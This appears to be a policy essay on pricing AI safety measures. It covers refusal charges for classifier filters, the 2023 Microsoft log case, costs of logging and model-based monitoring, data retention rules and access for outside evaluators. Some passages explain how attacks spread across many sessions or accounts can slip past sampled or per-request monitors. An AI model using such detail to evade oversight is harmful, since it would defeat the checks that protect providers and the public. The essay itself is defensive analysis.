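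A legitimate tester's bill looks like an attacker's, because both send many requests that the filter should block. A tester who ran the example test every week would pay $83,200 a year. Under Anthropic's rules, the same test of the cyber filter would be free, but the difference in price does not depend on which filter needs testing more urgently.

Charges for refusals also make a test harder to budget. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, can estimate what a test will cost and stop it at a spending limit. But UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that when a filter refuses a request before any output and a fallback model answers instead, Inspect leaves any charge for the refusal out of its estimate. The real bill can therefore exceed the limit. Anthropic documents a field in the response that gives the category of the original refusal, so an update to Inspect could probably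 include these charges. A refusal without a fallback can also get a score of zero, as if the model had tried the task and failed. Testers who don't check for this may pay for refusals and mistake them for a lack of ability.

### Alternatives

Charging for every refusal is the simplest rule, and it could be fair if the charge matched the provider's cost. By the time a filter stops a request, the provider has run the filter and may have started processing the input with the main model, but it hasn't generated any output, which is the expensive part. Anthropic's stated aim is deterrence, though, so the charge is more like a fine. Fines normally require some proof of wrongdoing, and a filter's classification is weak proof because it may be wrong.

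Not charging for requests refused before any output protects the hospital and the tester. It also lets attackers try for free, so it works only if rate limits cap the number of attempts. The June version of Anthropic's rules had neither a charge for these refusals nor a cap on attempts. The November version caps attempts in every category, which weakens the case for adding a charge.

Charging according to the false-positive rate is close to what Anthropic does, but the provider has to choose the right rate. Suppose 10 million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and a filter catches 950 of those while blocking 0.05% of the harmless requests. Even this low error rate means about 5,000 wrongly blocked requests, or 84% of all refusals. Most of the money from refusals would come from people who had done nothing wrong. In a category that attracts many attacks, mistakes would make up a much smaller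 share of the same filter's refusals.

Billing should therefore depend on the share of refusals that are mistakes. Anthropic refers to low "volumes" of false positives in its rules and says on its help page that false-positive rates are lowest in the billed categories, but it gives no number in either place. A provider could publish this share for each category and charge only where it stays below, say, 5%. Someone independent should check the figure, because the provider profits from a low one and defines what counts as a mistake. The provider should report the share separately for researchers doing legitimate work in a restricted field.

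Refunds on appeal would help customers with large bills. Appealing a single 40-cent refusal isn't worth anyone's time, and at five minutes each, the hospital's 5,000 appeals would take more than 400 hours. The provider could instead review a random sample of 100. If 90 of those refusals were mistakes, it would refund 90% of the bill, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Anthropic normally keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which would leave time for such a review. Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep would have to supply the records themselves.

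An exemption for registered testers would remove the $1,600 charge without making attempts free for everyone. The provider would have to vet the testers, and it should apply the same criteria to critics as to friendly evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company already has verification programmes that give approved security and life-science teams adjusted safeguards. Looser filters help teams study the model, but a team checking whether the ordinary filter works has to test against that filter, so it needs a billing exemption rather than a different model. Free access programmes for evaluators could include this exemption.

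A free allowance seems the best rule for everyone else. A provider could waive the charge for requests refused before output, up to 1% of a customer's requests in a month. The hospital would pay nothing for its refusals if it sent at least 500,000 requests that month. An account that sent 100,000 requests and had them all blocked would still pay $1,584. A customer could raise the allowance by sending extra harmless requests, but would have to pay for them. A small biology laboratory might exceed 1% through legitimate work, so it would need verification or a sample review.

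### Who should pay for running the filter

Filters cost money even when they block nothing, because they have to check every request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version of this kind of filter added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that the successor added about 1% and had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Both papers came out before Fable 5, whose filters cover more subjects and were far broader at launch, so neither refusal figure applies to it.

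If prices followed running costs, the early filter would have added about 24 cents to the $1.00 coding session described earlier. When the filter adds only 1% to running costs, the increase is one cent, much less than the existing price differences between models.

Providers have good reason to include the cost of running the filter in everyone's price. A provider can't know which requests are dangerous until it has checked them, so every request adds to that cost. If the filter were an optional extra, the customers it was designed to stop would be among the most eager to decline it.

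However, customers of one model shouldn't necessarily pay for another model's filters. Anthropic matches its safeguards to what each model can do, so the cost of a filter that only Fable needs should be part of Fable's price, not Haiku's. The cost of designing a filter, unlike the cost of running it, doesn't grow with the number of requests, so it belongs with the common costs of developing the model. For the August update, for example, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained the filter.

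The cost of free refusals could go into the general price too. If unbilled refusals made up 0.5% of all input tokens, the provider could recover their full price by charging other customers about $8.04 per million tokens instead of $8.00. The provider should publish this added amount, as with other safety measures in the basic price. A rise could mean that a filter is blocking more requests or that attackers are using more of the free allowance.

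## Charging for logs and monitoring

A filter checks each request as it arrives, so it can miss an attack spread over many requests that each look harmless. Finding such an attack requires a log and a person or program to read it. If the log is an optional extra, customers may discover that they have no record when they need one, as users of Microsoft's email service did in 2023.

### Microsoft's email logs

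In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read email. Early reports, such as Help Net Security's *Thanks Storm-0558! Microsoft to expand default access to cloud logs*, said they had breached 25 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which ran the official US inquiry, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers, whom the Board linked to the Chinese government, read the US commerce secretary's email and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

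The State Department discovered the intrusion after its security team saw several alerts on 16 June from a rule the team had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule analysed a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium audit product, which State had bought as part of a larger licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had the product.

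The Commerce Department also lacked the extra logging. Microsoft told Commerce about the intrusion a week after State's discovery and switched the logging on, but couldn't provide the earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first gave 21 June as the date the hackers accessed Commerce's data, but audit logs it provided later showed the date was 6 June. British investigators couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity because the British victims didn't have the logs.

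Customers on cheaper licences also had shorter records. An analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023) noted that customers with the E3 business licence couldn't look back before June 2023, while those with the more expensive E5 licence could look back to September 2022.

CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had already identified several logs that were critical for detecting attacks and cost extra on Microsoft's basic enterprise licence. In July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of log at no additional cost. Microsoft also raised the default retention period from 90 days to 180. It kept selling longer retention and tools for automated analysis in the premium version.

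Microsoft had planned to start the change in September 2023, but it extended the logs to all federal civilian agencies only in February 2024, after a six-month pilot. SC Media quoted a Microsoft specialist who said other customers would have to wait while the company checked that its systems could handle the load. Senator Ron Wyden compared Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services" and objected to it earning billions from security products while its own products had security flaws.

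When CISA announced the 2024 extension, it repeated its general principle that technology companies should provide "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration". Avoiding extra configuration matters too, because a customer who has to find a free log and switch it on may not do so until after an attack.

The Board recommended that all access to a customer's business data, including by the cloud company itself, should produce a log that the customer can see without paying more, and that the company should keep these logs for at least six months. The Board also wanted FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, to require free logs. It accepted that many customers would still have to buy tools to analyse the logs.

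### What the case proves

Selling the log separately left most victims without evidence. According to CISA's tests, the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in MailItemsAccessed, yet almost none of the victims had that log. Customers can buy most extras when they need them, but they can't buy a log of past activity that the provider never recorded.

The case is much weaker evidence that free logs would have exposed the hackers sooner. State's team had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, and it investigated the alerts even though the same rule had raised false alarms before. The Board wrote that buying the log alone "would not have been enough". It also heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

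The case doesn't show how many customers went without the log because of its price. Microsoft sold the log as part of a larger licence, so some customers may have objected to the cost of the rest of the licence, and others may never have considered buying it. Microsoft didn't have to buy logs from anyone, yet it still lacked the records to establish how or when the hackers stole its key. The Board blamed the intrusion on Microsoft's security failures, which included leaving a 2016 key active after March 2021, when it was supposed to be retired.

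A researcher could compare agencies that received the logs free in the February 2024 extension with agencies that already had the premium version, and count how many in each group had written alert rules a year later. If few of the new recipients had, lack of staff was probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

### What it costs to log a billion tokens

An AI log usually contains the user's requests and the model's replies. If the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, the log also contains the model's actions. One billion tokens of this text fill about 4 gigabytes, assuming four characters per token and one byte per character.

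The table lists separate costs for storing the log, searching it and having a monitor read it. The assumed storage price is three cents per GB per month, slightly more than Amazon has long charged for its standard storage. The assumed search service charges 50 cents per GB to index the text and half a cent per GB for each search. Model prices are from December 2026.

| What happens to one billion tokens | Cost |
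|---|---|
| Storage for 30 days | $0.12 |
| Storage for six months | $0.72 |
| Indexing for search | $2.00 |
| One search of the whole log | $0.02 |
| Reading by a model that charges $0.10 per million tokens | $100 |
| Reading by a model that charges $8 per million tokens | $8,000 |
| Writing the tokens in the first place, at $40 per million | $40,000 |

Storage is too cheap to justify a separate charge. Even if backups and encryption made it ten times as expensive, keeping the log for six months would cost $7.20, and the provider could easily spend more than that on metering and disputes. The hypothetical provider described earlier spent 40 cents per million tokens on logging, before fixed costs, because it had a model summarize every exchange.

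Logs that include images can cost more to store. An agent that operates a computer may take a screenshot at every step, and a million screenshots of half a megabyte each would take up 500 GB and cost $15 a month to store. That is still a small sum, but a provider could reasonably charge a customer that runs thousands of such agents for the space.

Having a model read the log is the only item expensive enough to need its own price. The last row of the table understates this expense relative to the customer's bill, because most of the text in a real log is input, which costs less than output. For example, a billion tokens of the coding sessions described earlier would cost the customer only about $15,400.

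Repeated text in the log can make reading it even more expensive. An agent often sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, the requests contain 1.05 million tokens but only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. A monitor priced at $8 per million tokens would cost $8.40 to read every request and 80 cents to read each passage once. A provider that sells monitoring by the token should therefore remove repeated text first or charge for it at the cached rate.

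Checking a monitor's alerts can cost more than running the monitor. A billion tokens is about 15,400 of these coding sessions. If the $100 monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of them, checking those 154 alerts at 15 minutes each and $60 an hour costs about $2,300. A customer with no one to check alerts gains little from a free monitor. Similarly, few of Microsoft's customers could have done what the State Department did with its log.

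### What providers include

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people use AI models, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen use technology that at least one major provider already has in production. For example, all four companies give customers token counts for their requests. These counts are mainly useful for checking the bill, but a sudden jump can also reveal that someone has stolen an account's credentials.

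The companies differ more in how they handle the text itself. The retention periods below come from Ansari and from Anthropic's *API and data retention*. An API is the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a model.

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse | OpenAI | 30 days by default |
| Google's logs for detecting abuse | Google | 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models |
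| Requests to other companies' models on Google's cloud, if the customer turns on logging | The customer, in its own database | As long as the customer likes |
| Conversations with most Claude models through Anthropic's API | Nobody, by default | Not applicable |
| Conversations with Claude's Fable and Mythos models | Anthropic, a cloud company or the customer | At least 30 days |
| Conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Anthropic | Up to two years |
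| Anthropic's activity feed for customers' compliance staff | Anthropic | Six years |

OpenAI and Google keep their abuse logs for their own investigations. A customer who wants to know why its agent deleted a file last month needs its own copy of the conversation. Saving one is cheap because every reply already passes through the customer's software, but someone has to set this up beforehand. Some of Google's logs also fall short of CISA's principle on configuration, because the customer has to switch on the logs of who accessed data. Google always records administrators' actions.

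Ansari's ratings cover whether the technology exists, which is a lower standard than whether it would catch a determined attacker. The paper tested each method against twelve combinations of attacker and skill level. Tracing requests to an identified account was relevant to six and adequate against only two. A provider that advertises "full logging" may therefore be selling working technology that would still miss a skilled intruder.

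Privacy can also make a customer's own monitoring more expensive. Anthropic offers some organisations "zero data retention", under which it stores no prompts or replies once it has answered. Batch processing, meant for work that can wait, costs half as much but doesn't qualify because Anthropic has to hold the data for 29 days. A law firm that uses Claude Opus 5.5 to read a billion tokens of its logs would pay $4,000 under zero retention, or $2,000 in batches if it let Anthropic store the data.

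### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention. They had to turn on storage for at least part of their account, or the API would reject their requests.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. OpenAI agrees that it needs to see activity over time. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote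 access in another.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real case that fits this argument, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The article doesn't explain how Anthropic found the operation, so the case is better evidence of the problem than of the remedy.

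The privacy objection came mostly from businesses that had promised their clients confidentiality. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company has to notify its customers and update its contracts when another firm starts holding its data. Many businesses must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported objections under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Thieves would also be tempted by a month of a bank's conversations, whoever stored them.

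Anthropic first responded by restricting access to the data. By default, its staff can't read stored conversations. A few approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. This protects customers against casual snooping, but it doesn't help a company whose contracts forbid it from sharing the data at all.

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. That month, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system to detect misuse without keeping readable customer data. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the safeguards were ready. Customers who disliked the rule could move to a rival or to an older Claude model, so competition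 seems to have limited how far one provider could go in making a safety measure compulsory.

The alternative went into public beta on 23 November 2026. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep prompts and replies for 30 days but can do so in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated software scans the records for signs of serious misuse. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't see the conversations.

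Anthropic doesn't charge for the scans, so the expensive part of monitoring is effectively included in the price of the model. The customer's cloud provider charges for storing the data, reading and writing it, and moving it out of the cloud. Anthropic told Metz that it expected the storage fees to be "immaterial", and the arithmetic supports this. A customer that uses a billion tokens a day would have 120 GB stored at any time, which costs $3.60 a month at the rate assumed above, while its coding sessions would cost about $460,000.

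Transfer fees could be larger. If moving data out of the cloud costs ten cents per GB and the software rereads all 120 GB every hour, the customer would pay $8,640 a month, or about 2% of its bill. If the software read only the new text, the fee would be $12 a month. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's equivalent, the data never leaves the cloud company's systems, so this fee may not arise. Elsewhere, a customer should ask how often the software will read the data, because the customer pays for the transfers required by scans that Anthropic designs.

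According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), these records are stored in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. A business that wants to investigate its agents' mistakes therefore needs a second, readable copy. Storing that copy would cost another $3.60 a month, but the business would also have to protect it.

Thirty days may also be too short for an investigation. The hackers in the Microsoft case had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so a 30-day log would have lost the start of the intrusion by the time the State Department noticed it. A 30-day log is enough only if monitoring detects the intrusion early.

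### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The law may require much longer retention than Anthropic does. Ansari points out that the AI Act's computing threshold for the largest models applies to training, not to individual requests. The Act's logging duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on Claude and sells it to a bank. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the software company to design the tool so that it automatically records events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation. This doesn't necessarily mean keeping every word. Each company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, the software company under Article 19 and the bank under Article 26. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. None of these articles binds Anthropic if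 it supplies only the general-purpose model.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

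A company that relies on a provider's default settings could break the six-month rule. Anthropic's 30-day storage period would be far too short. Even a 180-day default like Microsoft's would fall slightly short, because six calendar months last at least 181 days. Anyone who sells logs to customers with this duty should set the default slightly above 180 days.

The Act doesn't divide the cost between the software company and the bank. Whoever controls the logs pays first, and the contract determines whether they can pass the cost on. If the tool logs a billion tokens a month, six months of text take up 24 GB and cost 72 cents a month to store. Designing the log, restricting access to it and answering applicants who ask to see their data will cost far more, and most of that work falls on the software company.

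The software company could still charge the bank a high price for the logs, since the bank has little choice but to buy them. The bank has more bargaining power before it signs, when it can insist that the basic price include six months of readable logs and a free copy if it leaves. Article 26 also requires the bank to monitor how the tool operates, but it doesn't require a second model to read every record, so the $8,000 reading bill is optional even for a high-risk system.

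### Free logs, metered storage and sampling

Free basic logs suit almost every customer. A provider could keep the text of all requests and replies for 190 days, along with a record of who accessed it, and let customers switch off logging if they have a privacy reason. For a customer that uses a billion tokens a month, this would cost the provider less than a dollar a month. The main danger is that the free log becomes too basic to include what an investigator needs, such as the actions an agent took or the identity of the user. A buyer can check for such gaps by staging a small incident and trying to reconstruct it from the log.

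Metered storage makes more sense for screenshots, recordings and logs that a customer wants to keep for years. The price should stay close to the cost of the disks. At $5 per GB, for example, 500 GB of screenshots would cost $2,500, enough to make a customer delete them. The provider could also move old logs to slower, cheaper storage, since customers seldom need a two-year-old log within seconds.

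Sampling can save a lot on monitoring but almost nothing on storage. For a billion tokens, a customer that stores only one session in ten saves 65 cents over six months and can no longer reconstruct most incidents. A customer that stores every session but has the $8-per-million-token monitor read only one in ten saves $7,200 and can go back to the rest later.

Random sampling works badly against the attacks that logs are meant to reveal. Suppose an attack is spread over 20 sessions and the monitor reads a random tenth of all sessions. The monitor has an 88% chance of reading at least one of the 20, but if it needs at least three to recognise the pattern, its chance of reading enough is 32%. Reading every session from a few accounts, and switching to different accounts each week, would keep related sessions together, although an attacker who uses many accounts could still avoid detection.

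Using two monitors is usually a better way to save money. A cheap monitor reads everything, and a stronger one reads whatever the cheap one flags plus a small random sample, in case the cheap one misses something.

| Method | Cost of reading one billion tokens |
|---|---|
| The $8 model reads everything | $8,000 |
| The $8 model reads a random tenth | $800 |
| The $0.10 model reads everything | $100 |
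| The $0.10 model reads everything, and the $8 model reads the 2% it flags and a random 1% | $340 |

The $340 method adds about 2% to the coding customer's bill. A provider could include the cheap monitor in the basic price and sell the stronger one at cost. It should tell customers what share of their sessions each monitor reads, because someone who pays for "monitoring" can't otherwise tell whether it covers every session or one in ten. But it should keep secret which sessions are read, so that attackers can't avoid being monitored.

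## Giving outside evaluators affordable access

Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs far more than monitoring its logs, because the model has to carry out the test tasks itself, often several times. Outside evaluators who can't afford enough testing may conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

### What a thorough test costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a research project that compares AI agents on standard tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered subjects including coding, web browsing and customer service. The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes sharing test results, reported this and other costs in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), on Hugging Face.

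HAL's runs cost less than $2 each on average, or about $490 to test one model on one benchmark, but running a single agent on GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829. The cost depends on the model's price, how long it is allowed to work, and the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Spending more doesn't reliably give better results. On a test of web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

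HAL ran each combination only once, but agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that scored 60% on a single run scored only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running HAL's whole set eight times would cost about $320,000.

More realistic tests cost more. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, including grading by a model. OpenAI, which created it, also offers a version that skips running the code and costs less than half as much. More recently, a single run of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks with Claude Fable 5.1 cost about a third of what HAL spent on nine models, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tests differ.

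Cheaper access doesn't lower the cost of writing a test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against governments for it.

Researchers have shortened question-and-answer benchmarks enough to cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best method cuts computing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This works for ranking models, but it removes the tasks that would show that a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not.

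### How a small token budget hides ability

A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this budget affects results. AISI raised each model's budget step by step, rather than keeping it fixed, and recorded which additional tasks the model solved. Its cybersecurity analysis tested 11 leading models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 78 narrow tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness.

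AISI expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator with only the smaller budget would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about seven.

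Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found this in its own tasks and in 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that tests AI models. A budget that is too small therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and leaves the short ones unaffected. On a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A small token budget also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

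These are estimates from fitted curves, and AISI tested the link between task length and tokens only in cybersecurity and software. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the models stopped improving within the usual token budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code, so an evaluator doesn't need 50 million tokens for every test.

GPT-6.2 Astra's prices give an idea of what the larger budget costs. If 90% of the tokens are cached input (agents resend a lot of text), 8% are fresh input and 2% are output, the average price is $1.80 per million tokens. The table shows the most that the 78 tasks could cost.

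| Token budget per task | Total tokens in one pass | Cost of one pass | Cost of eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 195 million | $351 | $2,808 |
| 50 million | 3.9 billion | $7,020 | $56,160 |

The real cost would be lower, because the agent stops when it solves a task. But if OpenAI charged its 25% premium for caching on all the fresh input, the cost would go up by about 9%. If the evaluator's software didn't use caching, one pass with the larger budget would cost up to $33,696.

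An evaluator with $1,000 could afford two passes at 2.5 million tokens per task, but less than a sixth of a pass at 50 million. The evaluator would naturally choose the smaller token budget, which makes the model look less capable.

Evaluators can save money by first giving every task 2.5 million tokens, then continuing only with those the model hasn't solved. Suppose the model solves 50 of the 78 tasks in the first stage, using a million tokens each on average, and the other 28 use the full 50 million. One pass then costs $2,610, compared with $7,020 if all 78 tasks used 50 million.

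### Four ways to charge an evaluator

A developer can charge evaluators the list price or the incremental cost of serving them, or give them credits or free access. Suppose an evaluator makes all eight passes at the larger budget. Running the model costs the developer half the list price, and vetting and supporting the evaluator costs $5,000 in staff time. Both figures are assumptions, since developers don't publish them.

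| Terms | Evaluator pays | Developer gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $56,160 | Gains $23,080 |
| List price with a $1,000 credit | $55,160 | Gains $22,080 |
| Incremental cost | $33,080 | Breaks even |
| Free access | $0 | Loses $33,080 |

Charging incremental cost saves this evaluator 41%, but it would make a small test more expensive. Eight passes at 2.5 million tokens per task cost $2,808 at list price, but the developer's incremental cost would be $6,404, most of it for vetting. A developer that wants small evaluators to apply should therefore leave vetting out of the price and treat it as a cost of running the programme.

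Each $1,000 of credit costs the developer only $500 in computing. Credits work well for pilot studies, but they cover less than 2% of the bill for a test of this size.

Free access makes sense if the test is worth at least $33,080 to other people. That seems likely for a test that could reveal that a model with millions of users helps with cyberattacks. It is less likely when a tenth team runs the same benchmark. If computing power is scarce, the provider loses sales, and the cost of free access rises towards the full $56,160 plus staff time. Free access also needs a limit on quantity, as anything priced at zero does.

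### What the research programmes offer

Anthropic gives free credits to people who study AI safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) puts the usual award at $1,000, with more in rare cases. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the same mix of tokens costs $1.62 per million, so the usual award would pay for three passes over 78 tasks at 2.5 million tokens per task, or about a sixth of one pass at 50 million tokens per task.

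The programme doesn't cover fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a purpose) or unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for very few testing partners. Participants must also follow the ordinary usage policy, so a researcher who tries to trick Claude into giving forbidden help could face the same enforcement as an attacker. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them. Others can apply to a separate programme that pays for reports of successful attacks on the safeguards.

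Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, so anyone who just misses a review waits four or five weeks. It receives thousands of applications a month, doesn't reply to applicants it turns down, and reserves the right to reject any application for any reason. Researchers can buy access in the meantime, but that helps little if they applied because they couldn't afford it.

OpenAI's 2026 programme is much larger and has a different purpose. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the company promised free access for 100,000 researchers in science, mathematics and engineering, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each gets the equivalent of a $200-a-month subscription for a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, and can invite up to four colleagues.

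That is worth $2,400 a person, more than twice Anthropic's usual award, but it suits people who do research with AI better than people who test it. Participants get ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex. The announcement doesn't include credits for the API, which evaluators need to run thousands of tests automatically and control the token budget. Only researchers at universities with a lot of research activity can apply, which excludes independent testing groups.

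The programme also leaves out model weights and training data. Axios noted that many researchers who study AI itself say they need both. With the weights, they could examine how a model produces its answers and repeat a test after the developer has withdrawn the model. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to the weights helps prevent misuse. This is a serious objection for the most capable models, because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards, and the developer couldn't take the copy back.

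### The EU's promise of free access

The EU's code of practice for AI developers goes further than either programme. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, those that could cause harm on a large scale. Measure 3.5 of that chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires developers to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to models on the market. That includes:

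- the most capable version on sale;
- its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, where this exists;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what an attacker could do after getting past them.

Developers must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not train their models on the tests without permission, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A developer can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days.

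The main exception is for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. Smaller companies aren't exempt, but they can ask the EU's AI Office for help.

The word "adequate" is vague. The code is more specific about the full assessment before release, when evaluators must get enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. They must also get enough time, and the code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Measure 3.5 doesn't repeat these standards for models already on sale. A developer could therefore offer a free account with a low limit and argue that this is adequate, although the code says its measures should be read in light of their purpose of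 assessing and reducing risk.

Developers could fairly object to supplying computing budgets, because they would pay for however much the evaluator decides to use. A competitor could also pose as an evaluator to get free use of the model, and a large test just before a release would take chips from customers or from the developer's own safety team. These are good reasons to cap the budget and check who applies, but weaker reasons to supply no computing at all, since free access to a model is of little use to someone who can't run it for long enough. Who should pay evaluators for their work on a compulsory assessment is a separate question that belongs with the fees for such assessments.

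It is hard to tell from public information whether developers are keeping the promise. The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A signature doesn't show how many evaluators have received access or how much they could use.

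Anthropic's credit programme wouldn't satisfy Measure 3.5 on its own, because it excludes unreleased model versions, presumably including those with fewer safeguards. Its right to reject applicants for any reason also fits poorly with the duty to publish suitable criteria. Anthropic may meet the measure through other arrangements, such as its testing partnerships. The quickest way to check any signatory is to look for its published criteria. The AI Office can check more, because developers must report to it what access and resources they gave the evaluators who took part in a pre-release assessment.

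### Limits that work like prices

A developer can make access free and still prevent a thorough test. Evaluators told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They also often share a single access point with other testers, and its rate limit stops them from running large tests in the time they have.

Suppose a shared access point allows two million tokens a minute, including cached tokens, and four teams each want to run the 78 tasks eight times at 50 million tokens each.

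| Time before release | Passes possible with sole use | Passes possible for each of four teams |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 28 days | 20.7 | 5.2 |

With five days and a shared limit, none of the teams can finish one pass, however much money it has. A team can cut the token budget, run fewer tasks or skip the repeats, but the published result may look the same in each case unless the team reports what it left out.

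The number of passes an evaluator can run also depends on how the developer counts tokens. If cached input didn't count towards the limit, the same access point would allow ten times as many passes, because 90% of the tokens in this example are cached. The developer could make that change without adding much computing, because reusing cached text takes little.

When teams share an access point, one team's large run can also slow everyone else's, so the teams have to agree on a timetable and tell one another what they are doing. Separate accounts with separate limits avoid this and let the developer see which team needs more capacity. The developer should also tell evaluators whether blocked requests count towards the limit.

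Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should take place during training, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before its release. Evaluators would then need access for months. More time wouldn't solve every problem, because a rate limit that is tolerable for a four-week test could become the main obstacle to the longer work.

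### Depending on the developer's goodwill

Free access is worth a lot to a small organisation, so it gives the developer some power over that organisation. An evaluator who runs four tests a year, at $56,160 each, receives access worth $224,640. If the developer declined to renew it after a critical report, the evaluator would bear that cost, and the developer would not have to give a reason.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies provide access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan sees short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks as results of this dependence. The article doesn't describe any developer cutting off a critic. But evaluators might soften a report to avoid losing access, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

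The EU code forbids "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who follow its conditions. Closing an evaluator's account because of a report would clearly break this rule. Letting a credit grant run out is harder to classify, particularly if the developer rejects most applicants anyway and never explains why.

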